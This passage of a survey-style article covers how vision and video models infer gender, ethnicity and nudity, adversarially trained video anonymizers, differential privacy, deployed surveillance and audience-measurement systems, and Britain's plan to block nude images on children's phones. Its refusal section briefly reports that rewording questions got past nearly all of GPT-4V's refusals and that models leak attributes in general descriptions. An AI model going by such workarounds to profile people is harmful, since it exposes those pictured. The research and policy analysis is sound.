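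A model that refuses direct questions can still reveal the same information in a general description. GPT-4o refused every direct question but mentioned at least one of the five attributes in about 64% of its general descriptions, compared with about 95% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Open models may have learned this behaviour from their training data. Kim and colleagues counted more than 400,000 references to gender in the data used to train LLaVA. Explicitly telling four open models not to reveal such information had little effect, and most still answered nearly all the direct questions.

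Refusals are also inconsistent. In *VISTA* (2026), Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time when the person shown was Asian and 35.4% when the person was Black, while GPT-4o-mini refused less than 2% of the time for every ethnic group. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), which sent each request five times, a GPT model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with the same request to alter a photograph of a person. Tömekçe and colleagues found that rewording a question got past nearly all of GPT-4V's refusals.

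Some of the "unknown" answers in Zhang and colleagues' study could be refusals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "unknown" for gender on 86% of single frames, and *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that this model and GPT-5 often refuse to answer questions from earlier tests of social bias. If training made Claude reluctant to answer, its abstention rate would overstate how often the frames lacked evidence of gender.

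None of these refusal tests covers the leading models of late 2026. Results for older commercial models ranged from 2.4% to 100%, so they are a poor guide to what the new models would do.

### When attributes combine

All the scores so far treat attributes one at a time, although a profile combines them. Gender alone hardly narrows down who someone is. Together with a postcode and a date of birth, it is enough to single out 87% of the US population, according to an estimate cited by Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Privacy*. They propose a way to score how severe a privacy risk a picture poses when it reveals several attributes. It has four levels:

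| Level | Examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifies a person by itself | recognisable face, passport number | 330 |
| 2. Sensitive, or identifies with a little extra information | full name, health, ethnic origin | 30 |
| 3. Identifies only in combination | gender, age, occupation | 5 |
| 4. Usually harmless | belongings, home interior | 1 |

The score starts from the sum of the weights. A picture that reveals someone's gender, age and living room gets 5 + 5 + 1 = 11, while one that reveals only ethnic origin gets 30. A further step converts the sum to a scale from 0 to 1, where each level has its own range. Pictures whose most serious attribute is at level 3 score between 0.292 and 0.514, and those at level 2 score between 0.514 and 0.711.

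Attributes add up within a level, but the weights ensure that one attribute at a higher level always outweighs any number at lower levels. This fits poorly with the framework's aim. Postcode, date of birth and gender are all at level 3, so a picture that reveals all three gets a lower score than one that reveals only a full name, even if thousands of people share that name.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues used the framework to test eight models on 6,736 photographs, most of them from the VISPR collection. When asked only to rate privacy risk, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash ranked the pictures in roughly the right order, but their ratings were too low by an average of 0.20 and 0.17, and they placed only 32% and 40% of the pictures in the correct level. When also given an explanation of the four levels, they placed 63% and 70% correctly, and the ratings that were too high nearly balanced those that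 were too low. Individual ratings were still off by an average of 0.16 and 0.14, down from 0.23 and 0.20. Gemini still rated many middle-level pictures as almost harmless.

The reference labels also came from models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. An attribute counted as present only if both marked it, so Gemini was partly tested against its own labels. Compared with human labels on 65 pictures, models over-reported most kinds of attribute but under-reported race and ethnicity by about 25%. A tendency to avoid discussing race could explain the under-reporting, although people also often disagreed about whether a picture revealed race or ethnicity.

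## Experiments in removing sensitive attributes from video

Refusals protect people only from models that a company has trained to refuse. Another approach is to alter the video before anyone analyses it, so that software can still recognise what people are doing but can no longer detect their skin colour, gender or state of undress. Much of this research concerns home and workplace cameras that send footage to a company's servers. Wu and colleagues propose a design in which a chip in the camera alters the footage, so the servers receive only the altered version.

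### Training three networks against one another

Wu and colleagues' system consists of three neural networks. The anonymizer turns each frame into an altered frame of the same size. The utility model uses the altered frames to name the action, such as a push-up. The attacker model uses the same frames to predict the sensitive attributes. Training looks for the anonymizer and utility model that make this sum as small as possible:

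$$\ell\big(U(A(X)),\, y\big) + \gamma \max_{K} \Big[-\ell\big(K(A(X)),\, z\big)\Big]$$

$X$ is the original video and $A$ the anonymizer, so $A(X)$ is the altered video. $U$ is the utility model and $y$ the correct action. $K$ is the attacker model and $z$ the correct attribute labels. The loss $\ell$ is small when a model gives the correct answer a high probability. The part in square brackets measures leakage as the negative of the attacker model's loss, so it is highest when the attacker model is accurate. The "max" means that leakage is measured using the most accurate attacker model. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much leakage matters relative to action recognition.

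For a single label, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose the utility model gives the correct action a probability of 0.8 on lightly altered footage, and the attacker model gives the correct gender label 0.9. Heavier alteration lowers these to 0.6 and 0.5. With $\gamma = 2$, the sum is about 0.01 for light alteration and −0.88 for heavy, so training strongly favours heavy alteration. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the sums are almost equal, at 0.17 and 0.16. Wu and colleagues used 2 in one experiment and 0.5 in the others.

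Each round of training updates the anonymizer, then trains the utility model until it is accurate enough on the altered footage, and then trains the attacker model until it labels nearly all the training examples correctly. In the version that worked best, the anonymizer's step used the attacker model's confidence instead of this leakage measure, to favour footage that left the attacker model unsure. Wu and colleagues made this change because the original measure made training unstable. The change also avoids rewarding the anonymizer for making the attacker model always wrong about a yes-or-no label, which would reveal as much as if the model were always right.

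### Why defeating one attacker is not enough

An anonymizer can score well by exploiting the quirks of a single attacker model. For example, it might add a pattern that makes one network misclassify a person's gender while every other network still classifies it easily. Ideally, training would use the best of all possible classifiers, but nobody can search through all of them.

Wu and colleagues approximate this ideal in two ways. The first, restarting, periodically discards what the attacker model has learned and retrains it from scratch while the anonymizer stays fixed. The second uses an ensemble of up to eight attacker models trained at once. Each step changes the anonymizer to counter the most confident attacker model, then continues training all the attacker models.

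In their final test, they freeze the anonymizer and train ten new attacker networks on altered footage with the correct labels. This makes the test fairly demanding, because the attackers can learn what altered footage looks like. The reported score is that of the most accurate attacker.

*SPAct* (Dave, Chen and Shah, 2022) measured how much the opponent matters in a related system. Training the anonymizer against a fixed opponent lowered the cMAP for attributes in VISPR photographs only from 64.4% to 62.2%, while continuing to train the opponent as well lowered it to 57.4%.

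### Blurring, low resolution and learned anonymizers

Wu and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones on two main kinds of leak. In the SBU dataset, seven people act out eight kinds of interaction, and the attacker has to identify which of 13 pairs of people is on screen. In PA-HMDB51, the attacker has to detect which of the dataset's five attributes are discernible. The table shows some of the results, with better methods having higher action accuracy and lower attacker scores.

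| Alteration | SBU: action accuracy | SBU: pair identified | PA-HMDB51: action accuracy | PA-HMDB51: cMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 99.5% | 68.9% | 77.3% |
| Resolution lowered by a factor of 16 | 64.4% | 97.2% | 48.3% | 70.9% |
| Faces blurred | 88.3% | 98.5% | 66.2% | 74.3% |
| Whole bodies blurred | 58.3% | 43.4% | 40.8% | 69.2% |
| Learned, one attacker model | 83.2% | 73.6% | 65.2% | 70.1% |
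| Learned, eight attacker models with restarts | 82.2% | 47.7% | 64.6% | 70.1% |

Blurring faces did very little to protect privacy. Lowering the resolution made actions much harder to recognise, yet the attacker still identified 97.2% of the pairs, perhaps from the colours of people's clothes. Blurring whole bodies hid slightly more than the learned anonymizer did, but it ruined action recognition. The learned anonymizer therefore balanced privacy and action recognition better.

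Restarts and ensembles helped a great deal on SBU, although 47.7% is still far above the about 8% expected from guessing among 13 pairs. They made no difference on PA-HMDB51. Wu and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on that dataset to having used it only for testing.

Gender was harder to hide than faces on PA-HMDB51, where anonymization lowered average precision much more for faces than for gender. An anonymizer can hide a face by distorting one small area, but the body, clothing and hairstyle also indicate gender. Classifiers can detect gender from a moving skeleton, as described earlier, so some of the cues may be in the movements that the utility model needs.

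### What volunteers could still see

Wu and colleagues also showed altered versions of 30 clips to 40 volunteers and asked which attributes they could make out. In the table, recall is the share of cases in which volunteers could still make out an attribute that was discernible in the original clip. Precision is the share of their "I can tell" answers for which the attribute was discernible in the original clip.

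| Attribute | Recall | Precision | Precision of random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin colour | 12% | 98% | 51% |
| Face | 40% | 94% | 47% |
| Gender | 36% | 94% | 49% |
| Nudity | 9% | 61% | 48% |
| Relationship | 39% | 47% | 49% |

The paper concludes that the attributes are "not recognizable at all". That seems fair for nudity and nearly fair for skin colour, but volunteers still said they could tell gender in over a third of the cases where the original showed it, and they were rarely wrong when they said so. Their F1 score for gender (0.52) is lower than the score for random guessing (0.64), mainly because the random guesses were nearly always "I can tell", while the volunteers usually said they could not.

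The volunteers' accuracy at recognising actions also fell, from 96% on the original clips to 58% on the altered ones. A relative or carer checking an alert by watching the altered video would often misunderstand what was happening.

### Anonymizing without attribute labels

Wu and colleagues' anonymizer needs examples labelled with the attributes it should hide. Such labels are expensive. An anonymizer trained to hide skin colour may also leave a tattoo visible.

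Dave and colleagues replaced the attribute classifier with a network that learns to match a frame with another from the same video, picking it out from frames of other videos. Two frames of a person doing push-ups show the same skin, clothes and room, but the body's position changes. The anonymizer is trained to make the matching fail, which removes much of what the frames have in common. The utility model is trained alongside it, so the anonymizer also has to keep whatever reveals the action.

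The label-free method was almost as good as Wu and colleagues' method at hiding the attributes theirs had been trained to hide. It lowered the cMAP on VISPR from 64.4% to 57.4%, compared with 55.3% for Wu and colleagues' method, and both lost less than half a point of action accuracy. On a different set of VISPR attributes, the label-free method did slightly better, with a cMAP of 47.1% compared with 49.6%. Its lead was much larger when anonymizers prepared for scenes, such as a tennis court, had to hide objects, such as a tennis racket. The cMAP for objects fell from 11.9% to 6.4% with Wu and colleagues' method and to 1.4% with the label-free one.

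This breadth is useful if nobody knows what a future attacker will look for, but the user can't choose what to hide. A sports app that needs to detect the racket would lose it along with the player's skin colour, unless recognising the racket was part of the utility task.

### Hiding attributes across a whole clip

Both of these anonymizers process one frame at a time. If a different part of someone's face remains visible in each frame, an attacker who combines the frames may still recover the whole face. In *STPrivacy*, Li and colleagues therefore trained their anonymizer against an attacker model that processes the entire clip.

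The system cuts each clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels that last for two frames, so a clip of 16 frames at 112 by 112 pixels gives 392 blocks. It estimates how useful each block is for recognising the action and keeps the most useful 70% of the remaining blocks in each of three rounds, leaving about a third. In a video of someone pouring a drink, it blanks out the head and keeps the arms. A second stage scrambles the surviving blocks so that their outlines are hard for a person to make out, but a newly trained network can still recognise the action.

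After training, an operator can still change the share of blocks the anonymizer keeps. For example, a hospital could keep more blocks in video of a corridor than in video of a bathroom, without training a second anonymizer.

Aslam, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy*, choose the blocks more directly. Their network calculates how much attention each block gets for recognising the action and for predicting the sensitive attributes, and ranks the blocks by:

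$$s_i = \alpha_i^{\text{action}} - 0.5\,\alpha_i^{\text{privacy}}$$

A block showing a moving arm in a sleeve should score high, and one showing a still face should score low. A block showing a bare arm throwing a ball is harder to score because it reveals both the action and the person's skin colour. Such blocks limit how much any pruning method can hide without harming action recognition.

### Altering stored features

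SPLAVU, a method by Fioresi and colleagues, alters the features that a large pretrained network computes from video, rather than the pixels. A small added network rewrites the list of numbers that the pretrained network produces for each clip, leaving the pretrained network unchanged. The method suits operators who keep archives of features for searching or for several kinds of analysis.

The added network is trained with three aims. The rewritten features must still work for tasks such as recognising actions and detecting unusual events, and they must stay close to the original features so that they remain usable for tasks that were not part of the training. The third aim, privacy, is based on Dave and colleagues' idea. The system takes two frames from a video, repeats each one to make a motionless clip, and trains the network to make the features of the two clips dissimilar.

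The anonymized features had to stay close to the originals to work well across different tasks. Without that requirement, features from an added network trained only on action recognition still worked well for that task, but the score for finding when actions start and end in a long video fell from 60.8% to 3.8%. The requirement also preserves information about how people move. In the walking test described earlier, the original features matched people about 70% of the time, compared with 53.5% for features anonymized with the requirement and 26.7% for those anonymized without it.

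With features computed in advance, training the method on the HMDB51 videos took only 1.4 minutes. But the method protects people only if nobody else gets the original video. That video has to reach the computer that calculates the features, and the computer's operator would then have to delete it.

### How much of the signal is gone

Fioresi and colleagues report that leakage fell by over 35%. This figure comes from VISPR, where one network's cMAP fell from 63.6% to 41.1%. They divide the drop by the starting score, which would be right if random guessing scored zero. As explained earlier, it scores higher than that, and the paper gives no chance level for VISPR.

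It does give one for VP-HMDB51. The share of the usable signal that anonymization removes is:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\text{cMAP}_{\text{before}} - \text{cMAP}_{\text{after}}}{\text{cMAP}_{\text{before}} - \text{cMAP}_{\text{chance}}}$$

On this dataset, SPLAVU lowered the cMAP from 76.4% to 70.5%, where chance is 58.3%. It therefore removed about a third of the above-chance signal (5.9 of 18.1 points), compared with 37% on VP-UCF101. Action accuracy hardly changed, but anyone who trains a classifier on the anonymized features can still recover about two thirds of the signal.

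The same calculation allows a rough comparison with other methods on VP-HMDB51. It assumes a chance level of 58.3% for all of them, which should be about right because the chance level depends on how common the labels are. The figures for low resolution, SPAct, STPrivacy and Wu and colleagues' method come from tests by Li and colleagues.

| Method | Action accuracy, before and after | cMAP, before and after | Signal removed |
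|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution lowered by a factor of 4 | 51.4% → 31.3% | 75.6% → 69.8% | 34% |
| Anonymizer trained with attribute labels | 51.4% → 48.1% | 75.6% → 73.9% | 10% |
| SPAct | 51.4% → 48.6% | 75.6% → 73.8% | 10% |
| STPrivacy | 51.4% → 50.7% | 75.6% → 72.5% | 18% |
| SPLAVU | 72.6% → 72.1% | 76.4% → 70.5% | 33% |
| Block ranking, 90% kept per round | 81.1% → 79.6% | 76.6% → 70.3% | 34% |
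| Block ranking, 80% kept per round | 81.1% → 69.0% | 76.6% → 60.3% | 89% |

None of the methods that kept action recognition nearly intact removed much more than a third of the signal. Aslam and colleagues removed most of it in the last row, but action accuracy fell by 12 points. Their method may also remove less than this result suggests, because they measured leakage with a single type of image classifier, whereas Wu and colleagues reported the result from the best of ten classifiers.

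Because the labels record only whether an attribute is discernible, the table does not show how often an attacker would get someone's gender right.

### Attackers who know the anonymizer

Fioresi and colleagues also tried to reverse their own method. In one attack, the attacker uses examples of features before and after anonymization to train a network to restore the original features. Classifiers trained on ordinary features scored a cMAP of 58.8% on the restored ones, almost exactly chance level.

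This result comes from a weak attack, though the paper describes it as strong robustness. An attacker who skipped the restoration and trained a classifier directly on the anonymized features would score 70.5%.

In the other attack, the attacker has a full copy of the anonymizer and searches for original features that would produce the observed output. This brought the cMAP back to 73.7%, so only about 15% of the signal was still missing. Fioresi and colleagues consider such access unrealistic in most deployments. That is true of an outsider who has stolen a file of features, but the company that runs the anonymizer has a copy, and some of its employees and suppliers may too.

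### Stronger encoders and the gap between men and women

The networks that recognise actions best also tend to reveal the most about people. Fioresi and colleagues tested the unaltered features of several pretrained networks on VISPR. I3D, an older network, had a cMAP of 63.6%, compared with 70.5% for VideoMAE-B, 72.4% for V-JEPA and 75.7% for the very large VideoMAEv2-G. After anonymization, the features of I3D scored 41.1% and those of the newer networks about 50% or more. An operator who upgrades to a better network may therefore lose part of the benefit of anonymization.

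As a side effect, anonymization made action recognition fairer by narrowing the gap in accuracy between men and women. In Toyota Smarthome, a collection of videos of 18 elderly people doing everyday activities, accuracy was 70.9% for men and 65.2% for women. With anonymized features, it was 70.0% and 66.5%, so the gap shrank from 5.8 points to 3.5. Because the collection includes so few people, one unusual person could account for much of such a gap.

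A more controlled test had a similar result. Fioresi and colleagues built a biased training set in which 95% of the hair-brushing examples showed women and 95% of the examples of every other action showed men. A classifier trained on this set can learn to treat being a woman as evidence of hair-brushing. Using anonymized features instead of ordinary ones reduced the accuracy gap from 9.4 points to 5.4. When they swapped the sexes, the gap fell only from 5.0 to 4.0.

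### Weak and incompatible tests

In August 2026, Ul Amin and colleagues reviewed 32 papers on anonymized action recognition. Fewer than 10% tested an adaptive attacker, one who knows how the anonymizer works and designs the attack accordingly. Only 10% used a formal definition of privacy, 65% relied on improvised measures, and fewer than 15% checked whether the method worked on a different dataset. About 60% released no code.

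Even the same measure on the same videos can give very different results. Lowering the resolution of PA-HMDB51 by a factor of four cut the cMAP from 70.1% to 41.4% in Dave and colleagues' test, but only from 71.1% to 67.1% in Li and colleagues'. Dave and colleagues trained their attacker on VISPR photographs, while Li and colleagues trained theirs on other videos from PA-HMDB51. The attacker trained on similar footage recovered far more, so a test that uses an attacker trained on something else can make a weak anonymizer look strong.

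Papers also mix results from different tests. Aslam and colleagues compare their scores on VP-UCF101 with figures for two earlier methods, but those figures match the ones Dave and colleagues measured on VISPR photographs. Aslam and colleagues also give the same cMAP, 76.62%, for the unaltered videos in VP-UCF101 and VP-HMDB51, although another of their tables gives 75.58% for VP-HMDB51. Using the lower figure reduces the calculated share of the signal their method removed from 34% to 30% in one case and from 89% to 88% in the other.

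The review reports that Wu and colleagues lowered the cMAP from about 0.9 to 0.3, but their own results on PA-HMDB51 show a fall from 77.3% to about 70%. It also wrongly expands cMAP as "confusion-matrix average precision". Its counts of what papers tested are more useful than its estimates of how well the methods work.

### Shielding pictures from vision-language models

All of these methods assume that someone controls the camera or the archive. A person who posts a holiday video does not control the website or the model that a stranger might use to analyse it. They also usually want friends to be able to watch the video, so heavily altered footage is unsuitable.

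Image shielding makes small changes to the pixels, which people barely notice, to make a model misread the picture. The person applying the shield calculates these changes by testing how they affect a particular model. For example, the aim might be to make a vision-language model give a wrong answer, or no answer, about the gender of the person in the picture.

The main weakness is that the protection may not work against other models. Wu and colleagues criticize an earlier shield against ordinary recognition software for this reason. It was built to confuse one specific model, and Wu and colleagues expected that switching to another would probably defeat it. In Dave and colleagues' experiment with a fixed opponent, the anonymizer lowered the cMAP by only about two points when measured with a newly trained classifier, which gives this worry some support. Someone who shields a video today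 also cannot test it against next year's models, and the stranger can save the video and run those models on it later.

Shielding does nothing against human viewers either. It could at best make it more expensive to profile thousands of people automatically.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee that holds for every attacker, including ones nobody has thought of. It works by adding random noise, so that changing one item in the input has only a limited effect on the output. If $X$ and $X'$ are two inputs that differ in one item, a method $M$ has to satisfy, for every set of possible outputs $O$:

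$$\Pr[M(X) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(X') \in O] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, no output can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with one input as with the other.

This protects different things depending on what counts as an item. In the most common version, an item is one example in the training data, and developers add the noise while training the model. An attacker then cannot reliably find out whether your video was among the examples, but the finished model can still analyse a new video of you. The noise also greatly reduces accuracy. Ul Amin and colleagues report that an action recogniser by Luo and colleagues (2024) was right 76% of the time with $\varepsilon = 5$ and about 45% with $\varepsilon = 1$.

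*Video-DPRP* (A Nken, Mckeever and colleagues, 2025) applies the noise to the video itself. It turns each frame into a long row of pixel values and multiplies that row by a random matrix to make it much shorter. It adds noise to the compressed rows and to a summary of how their values vary together, then reconstructs a video from both. The method needs no training or attribute labels.

In this method, an item is a single frame, so the guarantee covers something that appears in one frame, such as a face that turns briefly towards the camera. It does little to protect skin colour or gender, which are usually visible from start to finish. By the standard rule for groups of items, $\varepsilon$ is 100 times larger for 100 frames together, so with $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor of 2.7 becomes $e^{100}$, which is no practical limit. A Nken and colleagues also test whether classifiers can still detect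 faces, gender and skin colour in the reconstructed videos. For attributes visible throughout a clip, evidence of protection has to come from tests like these, and the results apply only to the attackers tested.

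## Systems in use: video search, audience measurement and nudity scanning

Most of the anonymizers described above exist only in research papers, but police forces, shopping centres and phone makers have used attribute inference for years. Outsiders know about these systems mainly from journalists, regulators and the companies' own help pages. These sources can show that a system existed and what it inferred, but they seldom include error rates and can't show how many similar systems have gone unreported.

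### Police searches by appearance

A detective who has a description of a suspect but no name can search recorded video for people who match it. If the software has already labelled everyone who passed the cameras, a search for a woman with a red jacket and a rucksack takes seconds. Searching this quickly depends on storing labels about every passer-by, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with the crime.

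IBM developed software for searching video by skin colour, using footage that the New York police provided from the city's cameras. In *IBM Used NYPD Surveillance Footage to Develop Technology That Lets Police Search by Skin Color* (The Intercept, 2018), George Joseph and Kenneth Lipp reconstructed the project from company documents and interviews. By 2012, IBM was working on searches by hair colour, facial hair and skin tone. A later IBM product offered ethnicity labels such as "Asian", "Black" and "White".

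The police told The Intercept that they had only evaluated the body-search features, had told testers not to use the skin-tone search, and had stopped using IBM's software in 2016. The article is good evidence that IBM used footage of New Yorkers, who had no say in it, to help build that search, but not that any New York officer ever used it to look for a suspect.

In 2019 IPVM, a trade publication about video surveillance, reported that the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision was advertising a camera that could detect gender and distinguish Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, from Han Chinese. Hikvision took the page down after IPVM asked about it. The advertisement doesn't show who bought the camera or whether its labels were accurate.

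*One Month, 500,000 Face Scans*, a New York Times article by Paul Mozur (2019), gives better evidence of use. In one month, a police system in the city of Sanmenxia checked about 500,000 times whether people were Uyghurs. The article gives no reliable error rate, but errors would matter a great deal where few Uyghurs live. Suppose one in 1,000 people checked was Uyghur and the system wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. The 500,000 checks would then produce about 5,000 false flags and at most 500 correct ones.

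*How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition bans* (James O'Donnell, MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes Track, a newer American product that does not use faces. Track, made by the company Veritone, follows people across recordings from different cameras by gender, body size, hair, clothing and accessories. Veritone said that 400 customers used it, including police departments and universities, and federal prosecutors had begun using it in 2024. Some American cities and states restrict face recognition by police, and Veritone's chief executive presented Track as a way to find suspects where officers cannot analyse faces.

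The number of customers is a poor measure of how many searches they ran or how many of those found the right person. Filtering by gender is also risky, because whole-body classifiers get it wrong for several people in every hundred even on research footage, as described earlier. If the software has labelled a male suspect "female", a detective who searches only for men will not see him, and may spend time on someone else in similar clothes.

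### Cameras that estimate shoppers' age and gender

Shops and advertisers usually want totals rather than data about individuals. A camera beside a screen detects a face, estimates the person's age and gender, and adds one to a count. The operator can then learn, for example, that most people who stop there in the morning are women over 50. The operator could delete each picture right after counting the person and still have the totals.

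The Canadian property company Cadillac Fairview said its system worked this way. It had put small cameras inside the digital directories that visitors use to find shops at 12 shopping centres. Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the commissioners of Alberta and British Columbia investigated and published their findings in October 2020. They found that the system deleted the photographs quickly, but first turned each face into a list of numbers, and that a contractor had kept about five million of these lists on a server. Cadillac Fairview said it had not known about them. The commissioners also found 16 hours of video, some with sound, left over from tests at two of the centres.

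Few visitors could have guessed that a map was being used to estimate their age. The company pointed to stickers at the entrances that referred people to its privacy policy, which the commissioners considered inadequate. It had already switched the cameras off in 2018 and deleted data it did not need to keep for legal reasons. But it refused to promise to ask for express consent if it used such technology again, and the commissioners had no power to fine it.

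This case shows why a regulator's investigation is stronger evidence than a company's description. Investigators could examine the contractor's server, and what they found differed from what the operator believed about its system. Outsiders who see only a camera or a privacy policy cannot check what happens to the data.

The dispute in São Paulo was more about inference than storage. In 2018 ViaQuatro, the private operator of a metro line, installed advertising screens with cameras on platform doors. The software estimated passengers' gender, age and emotional reaction to the advertisements. ViaQuatro said that it kept only statistics and did not identify anyone. The consumer organisation Idec sued, and within weeks a judge ordered the company to switch the cameras off. A court awarded collective damages of 100,000 reais in 2021, and an appeals court later increased the sum to 500,000. Such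 cameras are harder to avoid in a metro than in a shopping centre, because a commuter may have no other way to get to work.

In a related system, tablets in Australian 7-Eleven shops photographed customers as they filled in a satisfaction survey. The software estimated their age and gender, and also computed a faceprint, a set of numbers for comparing faces, to catch people who answered repeatedly. Customers had completed about 1.6 million surveys by March 2021. Later that year, Australia's privacy regulator found that 7-Eleven had interfered with customers' privacy and ordered it to destroy the faceprints. An optional age question on the survey would have supplied some of the same information.

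These cases don't show how widespread such cameras are. They came to light because somebody noticed or complained, and a camera behind a screen may never attract a complaint. In February 2024, for instance, students at the University of Waterloo in Canada learned about the face-analysis software in a campus vending machine only because the machine displayed an error message with the program's name. The manufacturer said the machines estimated age and gender without storing pictures. The university decided to remove the machines.

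### Nudity warnings on phones and in video calls

Phone makers have taken a different approach to nudity, using software that reports what it infers only to the user. On an iPhone or iPad, a classifier on the device checks photos and videos for nudity, gore and violence. If it finds any, the device blurs the picture and shows a warning. Apple says it doesn't receive the picture or any sign that the classifier detected something.

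The children's version is called Communication Safety. If a parent has set a passcode for the phone's parental controls, children under 13 need it to see a flagged picture. The general version, Sensitive Content Warning, uses the same method. According to Apple, it covers Messages, the file-sharing service AirDrop, FaceTime calls and video messages, shared albums, and pictures that a user chooses to share in some other companies' apps. Live calls are probably the hardest of these to scan, because the software has to classify the video during the call, before it can combine scores from the whole recording.

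When Apple announced Communication Safety in August 2021, it planned to notify parents if a young child opened a nude picture despite the warning. MacRumors reported that Apple dropped the notification before release, which left the child to decide whether to tell a parent. Apple did not need to change the classifier to do this. The same inference can protect a child's privacy or expose it, depending on who receives the result.

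Android phones have a similar feature in the Google Messages app. SafetyCore, the software that classifies the pictures, runs on the phone and, according to Google, sends no pictures or results to the company. Someone who tries to open, send or forward a nude image first gets a warning. According to Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users*, a child with a parent-supervised account can also use the warning screen to block the sender. Parents control the setting, but the child gets a notification when they change it. In late 2025, Android Authority reported that Google was extending the feature from images to videos.

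These descriptions come mostly from the companies and contain no error rates. The British government wants to turn the warning into a block, which would make mistakes harder to ignore.

### Britain's plan to block nude images on children's devices

In March 2026, before the government set its deadline, the Conservative peer Lord Nash proposed an amendment that would require phones and tablets supplied in the UK to have software that prevents people from creating, viewing or sharing child sexual abuse material. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) includes the amendment's text.

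On 8 June, Prime Minister Keir Starmer gave Apple, Google and other technology companies three months to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images on their devices. In its announcement, *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*, the government threatened legislation with fines, and possibly criminal liability for executives as a last resort. Adults would have to prove their age to turn the block off. The next day, a minister told the House of Lords that the plan covered both old and new phones, and that a parent handing down a phone would only have to reset it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 9th June 2026* (2026).

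Apple had already introduced age checks for British iPhone users and switched on its safety features for anyone it had not verified as an adult. But the features did not cover the camera, search or most other companies' messaging services, so a child could still take a nude photograph and send it through another app. Google's public response was cautious, with a spokesperson saying in *Starmer tells Apple and Google to ban nude images on children's phones* that the company was working with British partners on solutions that preserve privacy.

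When the deadline expired, the government decided that the companies had not done enough. Culture secretary Lisa Nandy told the House of Commons on 8 September that both had made "significant commitments", including progress towards blocking nude images on children's devices instead of blurring them. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, she nevertheless promised a law requiring protection built into devices, as well as a requirement for apps that children use. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* that Nandy gave no date and that neither company's system blocked nude images across the whole device.

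The following day, the government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) set out what the law should achieve. The table compares this plan with the features described in the companies' help pages.

| | Apple's and Google's warnings | The government's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Where the software looks | selected apps and services | all features, including the camera and other companies' apps |
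| Response to nudity | blurs it and warns the user | blocks it |
| Default | depends on the product, country and account | on |
| Who can get past it | often the user, sometimes only with a parent's passcode | only someone who has proved they are an adult |

The plan is not yet law. Nandy said the government would reconsider whether it needed legislation if the companies built the protection themselves. On 6 October, the children's charity NSPCC published an open letter in which 106 MPs urged Apple and Google to act before Parliament forced them to.

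### The case for blocking

The case for the plan starts with sexual extortion, in which an offender may pose as another teenager, persuade a child to take a nude photograph, and then threaten to show it to the child's friends or family. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, runs Report Remove, a service for young people whose pictures may be online. It received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025, according to the government's September announcement. The charity Barnardo's found that about one in seven girls aged 13 to 15 had been asked to share a nude photograph of themselves.

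Blocking the camera would prevent such a picture from being taken, which the matching against known images described earlier cannot do. A block on the phone would also work when a child uses an encrypted messaging app, whose operator cannot see the pictures. The National Crime Agency, which leads Britain's fight against organised crime, supports device controls because they can prevent these pictures from being taken, but it also wants to restrict the platform features that offenders use to reach children.

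Supporters say the technology already exists. The British company SafeToNet sells HarmBlock, software that blocks nude content and stops the camera from taking a nude picture when it detects a child. The company says no data enters or leaves the application. This is some evidence that a block is technically possible, but it comes from a seller and does not show how often the software fails.

The statistics cited in the debate are better evidence of the size of the problem than of the plan's likely effect. One also changed meaning as ministers repeated it. According to the June announcement, 91% of reports of online child sexual abuse in 2024 contained material that children had made themselves. Nandy told MPs that 91% of the images were self-generated, which is a different claim because a report may contain many images and counts if even one is self-generated. The official record, Hansard's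 *Online Safety* (2026), attaches a correction to the passage, and the government's press release of 9 September again gave the figure as a share of reports.

NSPCC's *MPs demand action from Big Tech* (2026) estimates that British police will have recorded 11,400 offences involving abuse images since the June deadline was set, or about 100 a day. Some of those offences will have begun with a child's own phone, and a block might have prevented them. It would not stop adults from exchanging old pictures on devices without the block. No published figure separates these two kinds of offence.

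### Privacy objections

Critics accept that children need protection but object to how the plan would provide it. The encrypted messaging service Signal responded on the day of Starmer's speech with *Surveillance Is Not Safety* (2026), which argues that the plan would force everyone in the UK to prove their age, have all their content scanned, or both, just to communicate. Signal also expects the plan to give Apple, Google and Microsoft more control over people's most personal information.

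Under the plan, an adult who wants to send a partner a nude photograph would first have to pass an age check, because the phone has no proof of its owner's age. Adults who would rather not show a passport or scan their face would have to keep a filter meant for children. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, warned in TechRadar's *‘Surveillance is not safety’* (2026) of identity checks for the whole population. How intrusive these would be depends on the method, since a phone that stores only "over 18" reveals much less than a database of identity documents.

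The government says companies must introduce the block without collecting any data. Apple's and Google's existing features suggest this is feasible, since they already analyse pictures without sending them anywhere. According to TechSpot, Signal replied that checking private pictures before people can send or see them makes inspection normal, even if nothing leaves the phone.

The critics' larger fear is that a future government could require the same software to detect other content or report what it finds. That would take new rules and changes to the software, but the scanner would already be on every phone. TechRadar's *A spy in your pocket?* notes that critics expect this expansion to be easy. Some supporters of the plan already want it to go further. In May 2026, joint recommendations published by the Internet Watch Foundation, IWF (2026), called for nudity blocking on children's devices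 and for ministers to consider compulsory detection and blocking of child sexual abuse material on all devices, including adults' devices. Many people would welcome that, and it would not involve reporting anyone to the police, but it shows that the worry about a wider scope is more than speculation.

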